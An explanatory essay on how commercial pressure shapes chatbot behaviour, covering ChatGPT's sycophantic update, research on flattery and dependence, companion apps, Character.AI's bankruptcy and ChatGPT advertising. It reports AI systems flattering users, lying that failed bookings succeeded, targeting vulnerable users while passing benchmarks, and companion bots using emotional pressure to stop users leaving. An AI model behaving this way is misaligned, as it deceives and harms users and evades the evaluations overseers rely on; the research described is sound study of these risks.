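In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users protested that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In April, by contrast, the loudest complaints had been about too much praise. The protests don't show how many subscribers felt either way, but some of the August protesters were attached to GPT-4o and so had a reason to keep paying for it.

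That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. By then OpenAI was letting users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "friendly" or "candid".

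OpenAI does not seem to have wanted a sycophantic product. Its guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the April update, and it released GPT-5 even though some people might dislike a less validating model. But when GPT-5, the safer model, failed to win users over, management treated that as an urgent commercial problem.

### Do people come back for flattery?

Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people a flattering chatbot or a critical one. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking for advice was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour.

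In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite (wording from an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

After these live conversations, people with the approving chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than people with the disapproving one. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43 to 62 per cent more in the right and were 21 to 28 per cent less willing to make amends.

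Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher across the three experiments. In the live conversations, they said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the approving chatbot again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. People thought less of a reply when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

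These results support the idea that flattery can bring people back, but Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. They also asked what people intended to do after a single conversation, which is weaker evidence than a record of who returned or renewed a subscription.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a comparison closer to the choice a company faces. They gave some of their 1,500 participants an ordinary chatbot, others a more sycophantic one, and the rest none. Each person completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with someone else, and said which way they were leaning before getting any advice.

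Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial view than against it. People rated a more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. They suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

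The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted it would push those decisions further apart. A chatbot can evidently favour a person's existing view and still mention enough facts and objections to change their decision.

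The two papers are consistent if people enjoy some approval but tire of too much. A company would then gain by making an unusually harsh chatbot warmer, but would gain little or even lose users if its chatbot was already quite flattering. By that reasoning HH was too flattering, but OpenAI's tests did not reveal this because the people who tried HH liked it and came back more often. The papers' results may also differ because of their subjects, since people may want more reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

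### What average ratings can hide

Five months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiments used small open models, with other language models playing the users, in conversations about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

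After only a few rounds of training, the models encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. After this training, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than the original model's.

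On a service with 500 million weekly users, 2 per cent is 10 million people. If the model served them badly, the average satisfaction measured in an A/B test would hardly change, and their thumbs-ups would count as a success.

Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking task it led to subtler manipulation. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk people out of booking at all. The study involved no real users, so it shows what training on approval can do but not how often this happens in commercial products.

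### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

The problem persists in later models. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark from September, tests eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 390 scenarios designed to reveal sycophancy. With ordinary instructions, failure rates ranged from 26 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

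Another 110 scenarios in the same benchmark test whether a model offers support when the user deserves it. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made them worse at giving deserved support. A company that wants to avoid flattery therefore has to do more than make its chatbot blunter, and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-5 suggests that users notice when a chatbot becomes colder.

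*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) tested a model with instructions that made it more objective or more sycophantic. On questions about social situations, the model validated users in 78 per cent of answers without special instructions, 50 per cent with the objective instructions and 94 per cent with the sycophantic ones. Its general knowledge stayed about the same, but the more sycophantic versions gave up accurate answers more easily when users pressed them. A model can therefore become much more flattering without doing noticeably worse on questions of knowledge, which helps explain how HH could pass OpenAI's other tests.

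### How much comes from the need for revenue

A developer with nothing to sell could run into the same problem. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer, and that the reward models developers train on people's choices often score such answers higher too. Using those choices to make a chatbot more helpful may therefore also make it more flattering.

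Some sycophancy appears before that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce the answers people prefer. On three tests, the models had reached at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy score before preference training began. That training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

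The finding may not apply to ChatGPT. The three models are small, and larger commercial models wrote many of the example answers they learned from. Those commercial models had already gone through preference training, so human approval may have influenced the small models indirectly.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy has more than one origin. The study tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and more strongly if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user simply objected to an answer they had given, these models mostly kept to it, while every version with further training backed down more easily.

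Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models trained only to predict text often abandoned correct answers under pressure. They let the models write freely and had another model judge the answers, while Yao and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models gave to each option. It is still unsettled how much each stage of training contributes to this behavior.

ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering after the April update, in which OpenAI changed several things at once. Restoring the earlier version, GG, undid that increase. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI thinks that rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings contributed, but only the company could measure the effect by training the model again without that reward. The reward cannot explain all of the flattery, because GG was already too flattering a month earlier.

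The decision to launch shows the link with revenue most clearly. A charity might also train its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings to be helpful, but it would have less reason to treat more frequent use as a success in itself. OpenAI had such a reason, and it released HH against the advice of people whose job was to judge the chatbot's tone. But employees' accounts can't show what managers would have decided if the company had not needed investors' money. The wide range of results in *FIGS* also suggests that commercial pressure leaves developers considerable choice, since the companies behind Grok and Gemini both compete for paying customers.

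Some of that pressure works against flattery. A business that uses a chatbot to check contracts or computer code wants it to find mistakes, and may stop paying if the chatbot approves bad work. Suppose a lab earns $60 million from consumers and $40 million from businesses. If flattery raises consumer revenue by 3 per cent but reduces business revenue by 5 per cent, the lab gains $1.8 million and loses $2 million, a net loss of $200,000.

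A lab may be able to avoid that trade-off by treating the two groups differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared the consumer versions of four chatbots with the versions developers use through an API, and found that how people access a model affects how sycophantic it is. Good results for business customers therefore don't guarantee that consumers get the same treatment.

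Consumers increasingly use ChatGPT for things other than work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI, which uses an automated system to classify a million consumer messages a month. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of requests related to work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent. Requests for help with writing fell from 34.1 to 21.4 per cent. Practical guidance has been the largest category every month since March 2025.

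The figures leave out business accounts on the Enterprise plan and OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate work use. They are also shares of a growing total, so the number of work requests may well have risen. Practical guidance also covers more than personal dilemmas, but OpenAI said after the April update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A user who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon finds out whether it works, but one who asks whether to forgive a friend may never know if the advice was good, so OpenAI can learn little from a thumbs-up on that advice except that the user liked hearing it.

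## Companion chatbots: products that sell a relationship

Companion apps are chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The companies behind them sell affection, whereas ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a fault in a general assistant. Character.AI and Replika are two of the best known companion apps. Character.AI users choose from a huge range of characters, mostly created by other users, as Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Replika gives each person a single companion.

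### What people pay for and why they return

Character.AI lets people chat for free and has earned most of its revenue from a $9.99 monthly plan with extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Replika charges for the relationship more directly. In March 2023, the company told Reuters that a $69.99 annual subscription let users make their Replika a romantic partner and talk to it by voice. About 250,000 of its 2 million users subscribed.

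Several features encourage people to come back. A companion keeps the same persona, meaning its name and personality, from one conversation to the next, so it seems like the same individual each time. Memory lets it ask how yesterday's job interview went, and a user who moves to a competing app has to start again with a companion that doesn't know them. Notifications can look like messages from a friend. Companies then limit free use, which leads some attached users to pay. The investor-research firm Sacra says in its profile of Character.AI that engaged users often subscribe when they reach those limits.

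### Character.AI's accounts

Not enough of them did. On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure that lets a company keep operating under court supervision. The figures below come from chief executive Colin Adams's declaration to the court, as reported by 404 Media and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 figures are monthly averages calculated from eight-month totals.

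| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Compute, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Compute, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue, best month | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | 5.3 |

In its best month, Character.AI's revenue was less than its monthly spending on compute alone in 2026, when compute costs were the lowest of the three years. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

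The app's monthly revenue of $2.8 million equals about 280,000 subscriptions at $9.99 each. It had 20 million monthly users in early 2025, or about 70 free users for every subscriber, compared with 11 for ChatGPT. Divided among 20 million people, the 2026 compute bill comes to 35 cents each a month. By this rough calculation, every $9.99 subscription had to cover about $25 of free use. These figures come from different months, but better ones would probably not close such a wide gap.

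The company tried most of the remedies available to Marlow. It moved to cheaper chips, cut staff and replaced its own models with open-weight ones, which other developers publish for anyone to run. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Its legal costs were heavy, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered the business unsustainable even without them.

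Other companion apps have earned more per user than Character.AI, whose revenue of $30 million in mid-2025 came to about $1.50 per user. Sacra puts Chai's annualised revenue at about $40 million from just over 10 million users, or nearly $4 each. Chai also kept costs down by using smaller models. Replika earned more per user than Character.AI because it relied more on subscriptions.

### Replies to a user who tries to leave

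*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in 12 to 23 per cent of conversations in three sets of records. Goodbyes were more common in long conversations, so the chatbot's reply to a goodbye matters most for the heaviest users.

The researchers tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies tried to keep the user there by emotional pressure or by ignoring the goodbye. None of the replies did this in the sixth, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose.

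| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads at the time | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion claimed it would suffer, hinted that it had something else to tell the user, or described grabbing the user by the arm.

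To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion they had built, then say goodbye. People stayed an average of 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, and between 42 and 98 seconds after a manipulative one. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary farewell. In another experiment, this reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

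The hint made people curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot.

Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 after it said "I exist solely for you". The average was 43 after the hint, close enough to the neutral goodbye that the difference could be chance. A company could therefore use the hint, the most effective tactic, without provoking the resentment that the cruder ones caused.

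An app with advertising can use the extra minute to show another ad, but a subscription app gains only if more users renew. The experiments did not measure renewals. They also used people's first conversations with a chatbot, so they cannot show how someone would respond to a companion they had been talking to for a year.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the developers intended these replies. Developers might have written them into the chatbot's instructions, or training might have produced them by rewarding longer conversations. On Character.AI, a user may also have written a character as a jealous lover. When Wired asked about the findings in 2025, Replika said that its companion lets people log off easily and encourages them to take breaks.

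### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tested whether a chatbot's style affects its users' well-being. The 981 participants used ChatGPT every day for four weeks and sent more than 300,000 messages in total. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

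None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or dependent. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether having one helps or harms people.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot for 21 days or, as a comparison group, played word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. Both trials are reassuring about short-term use by ordinary volunteers, but they are weaker evidence about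 people who seek out a companion and keep it for years.

Studies of those users are more worrying, but it is harder to tell cause from effect in them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and linked this to less contact with other people. This could be because companions replace friends, or because people who lose touch with friends turn to companions. In one survey of students who used Replika, 90 per cent were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. The app may attract people who are already lonely, so this figure doesn't rule out that it helps them.

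Many users say that companion chatbots help them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites long-term studies of Replika in which participants described friendship and emotional support. It also describes a group of "satisfied dependents" who were less lonely but reported more problematic use. In the student survey, 3 per cent said that Replika had stopped them from having or acting on suicidal thoughts. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage extreme attachment, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. It also cites several studies that link companion use with greater loneliness on average, and describes a smaller group of users whose dependence grows.

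These findings can all be true if most people gain a little or are unaffected while a minority become dependent. An average result, like a thumbs-up rate, can hide that minority. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants described turning to companions more and more for reassurance. One was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

### Lawsuits and laws

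In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas the chatbot had expressed.

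Garcia and three other families settled, and their cases ended in October 2026 before any trial. Moen, who works from court records, found that by October 25 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

States have also sued. In a filing made public in October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to harm or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The company has added safeguards since the conversations in the filing took place. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but one reporter's test could easily miss rare behaviour. In November 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

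The legal risk extends to general assistants, because people confide in them too. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida's suit in June. The attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The states rely on consumer-protection law, so they may be able to win by showing that OpenAI misled customers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

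New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. Both require operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that the companion is not human. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to give users they know to be minors similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, and to take measures to keep sexually explicit images from them. It also lets people injured by a violation sue the operator.

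Neither law, as passed, bans manipulative farewells or restricts how companies charge. An early version of California's bill would have stopped operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that provision.

### The revenue model or the product

The evidence links harm more closely to the product and the people who use it than to how the company charges. Among the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested, those with advertising included the apps with the highest rates of manipulation, but also Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Flourish sold no paid extras, but it also had a different purpose, and it is impossible to tell from one app which difference mattered. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier use was associated with worse outcomes even though the participants were not paying customers of a companion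 app.

Revenue still affects how a company responds to a known problem. Character.AI needed more subscribers and advertising income, so anything that reduced use cost it money. No study has randomly assigned users of the same app to different ways of paying, which would be the most direct test of how much this matters.

Financial trouble can also harm users who are already attached. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted with something like grief, and participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* were distressed when their companions' behaviour changed. A company that switches to a cheaper model to save money may cause the same distress without meaning to. Closing the app would be worse, and in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

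Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney is to pay another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property.

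The sale includes users' conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. The attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Under the terms announced on December 2, adults keep their characters and chat histories, and the buyer does not receive minors' accounts or data. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

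## Advertising in ChatGPT: from last resort to a source of revenue

Advertising did not save Character.AI. OpenAI, which has far more users, has also started selling ads, and in ten months its annualised advertising revenue has grown from nothing to $3 billion.

Speaking at Harvard in 2024, Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" and the idea of combining it with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a "last resort" business model* (2026). He thought advertising set a company's incentives somewhat against its users'. Search Engine Land quotes him as liking that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers had not influenced its answers. He later softened, saying that he enjoyed Instagram's advertisements and that OpenAI could probably find a kind that benefited users, though he did not yet know what kind.

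### The rules OpenAI set

On January 16, 2026, the day it launched the $8 Go plan worldwide, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements. In OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the executive Fidji Simo set out five principles. The first is that advertising should support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible. The other four are promises to users:

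- Advertisements do not influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation, and there will always be a way to avoid advertisements, including a paid plan without them.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

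Outsiders can easily check whether an advertisement is labelled, but checking what OpenAI optimises for is much harder because that depends on internal targets and training methods.

The test began on February 9 with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could opt out if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI does not show ads to people who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. At the start, it also kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

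In the same post, OpenAI said three things would "always remain true": answers stay independent, conversations stay private, and people keep meaningful control. These don't include the pledge about time spent. OpenAI has not withdrawn that pledge, and its later posts still refer to the principles as a whole, but it may be the hardest principle for OpenAI to keep because the company set a target for daily users in October 2025.

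### How OpenAI chooses and sells advertisements

In February, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user had responded to. If several advertisers matched, it showed the most relevant ad first.

By October the process had become more elaborate, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find possible advertisements. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation. Filters then check each candidate's relevance, the likely response and the advertiser's remaining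 budget. An auction decides which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the advertisement.

All of this runs separately from the model that answers the user, so a fault in the advertising system does not delay the answer. The separation also makes the promise of independent answers more believable, because the answering model does not need information about who is paying.

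OpenAI has also changed how it charges advertisers. During the pilot, they had to spend at least $50,000 and paid each time an advertisement appeared. In May, OpenAI removed the minimum and let them pay per click instead, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used either pay-per-click pricing or bidding aimed at a result such as a sale, as OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers can measure those results with a pixel, a piece of code on their website that reports what visitors do there.

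Knowledge of the user is more valuable when advertisers pay per click. Suppose a hotel bids $4 a click and a luggage shop bids $2.50. If 1 per cent of users would click on the hotel's ad and 2 per cent on the luggage shop's, the platform earns an average of 4 cents each time it shows the hotel's ad and 5 cents each time it shows the luggage shop's. The platform therefore earns more if it can predict who will click, and past chats help it do so.

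| | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with advertisements | Free and Go | Free and Go |
| Countries | United States | 89 by October |
| Choice between advertisers | Most relevant to the chat | Auction, after checks for relevance |
| Payment | Per showing, $50,000 minimum | Per showing, click or result, no minimum |
| Advertisers in each placement | One | Usually one, with a test of several |
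| Format | Below the answer | Also a visual format during image generation |

In its test of placements with several advertisers, OpenAI uses a second-price auction, in which the winner pays slightly more than the next-highest bid (MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*). OpenAI announced the visual format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). These changes are consistent with the January principles, which left OpenAI free to choose how to select and price advertisements. But the system now resembles the rest of online advertising much more than the cautious February test did.

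### Revenue so far

OpenAI announced on August 31 that advertising had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue, less than 200 days after launch. Chief financial officer Sarah Friar said in early December that the figure had been $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the safer guide to normal revenue, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days of the year for online shopping.

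Axios cites a Reuters report from March that the American pilot had brought in more than $100 million after six weeks, but EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* describes the same sum as an annualised pace. The annualised figure fits the later figures better, because actual revenue of $100 million in six weeks would already have been a pace of about $870 million a year.

The distinction also matters for judging whether OpenAI will meet its target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. The latest run rate is above the target, but the year's revenue will almost certainly be far below it. If the rate rose steadily between the reported figures and stays at $3 billion throughout December, the year's total will be only about $900 million.

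Advertising's $3 billion is still only about 6 per cent of OpenAI's total annualised revenue. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts that total at roughly $50 billion, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The total had barely changed in two months, so advertising, which is still growing quickly, has become more important to OpenAI's case to investors.

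It is less clear how well the advertisements work. OpenAI cites an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on advertising over 28 days. If the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods, that leaves 90 cents, a loss of 10 cents per advertising dollar. Some of those customers might also have bought without the advertisement. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Neither the success story nor the complaints come from a representative sample.

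OpenAI also seems to have had more ad space than it could sell. In September it opened ChatGPT to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, 2026, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*). It later signed deals with the advertising technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused space (The Information, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*).

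### What a free user has to earn

ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion free users. The table compares advertising revenue per free user with the cost of 50 cents a month from the earlier invented example. The last row uses OpenAI's advertising revenue target for 2030, as reported by Axios, and today's number of free users.

| Advertising revenue a year | Per free user a year | Per free user a month | Share of a 50-cent cost |
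|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.91 | 8 cents | 15% |
| $3 billion | $2.73 | 23 cents | 45% |
| $6.6 billion | $6.00 | 50 cents | 100% |
| $100 billion | $90.91 | $7.58 | 1,515% |

If the assumed cost is about right, OpenAI must more than double its December rate for advertising to pay for free use. At $1 a month per free user, it would need $13.2 billion a year. The calculation is rough because Go subscribers also see advertisements, while minors and people in some countries do not. Choosing an advertisement also costs money, because a language model has to read the chat.

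To meet the 2030 target, OpenAI would need to earn nearly as much from each free user as a Go subscription costs today, and advertising would bring in much more than free access costs to provide. With more users, OpenAI could reach $100 billion while earning less from each, but even with 2 billion it would need over $4 a month per user.

### What advertising rewards

An advertisement can cover the cost of a free user's message, whereas a subscriber's extra message brings in no more revenue. But most messages have no obvious connection with a purchase. Search Engine Land reports that SE Ranking, a company that makes search marketing software, tested more than 50,000 prompts with commercial intent and found advertisements on 26 per cent of them.

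The next example uses that 26 per cent, but its other numbers are invented. Each message costs a tenth of a cent to answer. An advertiser pays $3 a click, and 1 per cent of users click, so each time an advertisement is shown, it earns 3 cents on average. In the last column, the company knows the user well enough to double the chance of a click.

| | Typical user | Chats twice as much | Shops more | Shops more, and the company knows him better |
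|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Share about purchases | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Advertising income | 19.5¢ | 39¢ | 78¢ | 156¢ |
| Cost of answers | 50¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Result | −30.5¢ | −61¢ | 28¢ | 106¢ |

The company loses money on the typical user, and twice as much if that user chats twice as much. But once a user asks about purchases often enough, every extra hour is profitable, and the company has a reason to keep them talking. Before that point, it gains more by steering conversations towards things they might buy and by learning what they like. Unsold ad space weakens the incentive to keep users talking, because an extra conversation earns nothing if no advertiser wants to appear in it.

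OpenAI could respond to these incentives without letting advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. It could have ChatGPT suggest more follow-up questions about products, encourage people to leave memory on, or train the model to make people return more often. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users is a warning, because return visits counted in the update's favour even before OpenAI sold advertising.

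Keeping advertisements out of conversations about health and mental health removes OpenAI's most obvious reason to prolong intimate conversations. But those conversations can still build a habit of using ChatGPT, and someone who confides in it may later ask about products, where it can show advertisements.

Advertising can also raise subscription revenue, because some free users may pay to avoid it. A free user who wants to avoid advertisements without losing messages needs Plus at $20 a month. If one free user in 200 upgraded for that reason, OpenAI would gain $1.3 billion a year in subscriptions, before the cost of serving those users. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* forecasts that 6 per cent of users will switch to a paid plan. People often say they will pay and then do not, but even a small fraction of that number would add meaningful revenue.

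### Whether people notice and trust advertisements

Every advertisement SE Ranking saw appeared below the answer, as OpenAI had promised. About one in seven had essentially nothing to do with the prompt, which makes them poor value for the advertiser but easy to recognise as advertising.

An advertisement within the answer is harder to spot. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that included personalised product advertisements in its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred replies that contained hidden ones. When they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and trusted the chatbot less.

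OpenAI does not do this, so the experiment provides little evidence about ChatGPT's present advertisements. It does show why a company that started using hidden advertising could not rely on user ratings to reveal the problem. Hidden advertising might do well in an A/B test for the same reason that flattery did.

The experiment also does not show how a model behaves when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. If a model has information that a sponsored hotel is worse than its rival, its developer's instructions and training will influence whether its answer favors the sponsor or the user. OpenAI avoids this problem as long as the model that writes the answers has no information about sponsors.

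There is less evidence about ChatGPT itself. OpenAI said in March that advertising had not changed its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not explain in those posts how it measures trust, and people who have learned to ignore ads may not bother to dismiss them.

Independent researchers Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and found that those representing people with lower incomes were more likely to see advertisements, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Because the accounts were simulated, the study could not show whether real people trust or follow the advertisements.

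### The case for advertising and the case against it

OpenAI's main argument is that advertising lets people use good AI without paying for it. Friar said in Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026)). The argument has some force, because without another source of income OpenAI would have more reason to restrict free use. In August it removed the limit on free text chats the same week it announced advertising in five more countries. The timing fits Friar's argument, though cheaper models may have made the change possible anyway.

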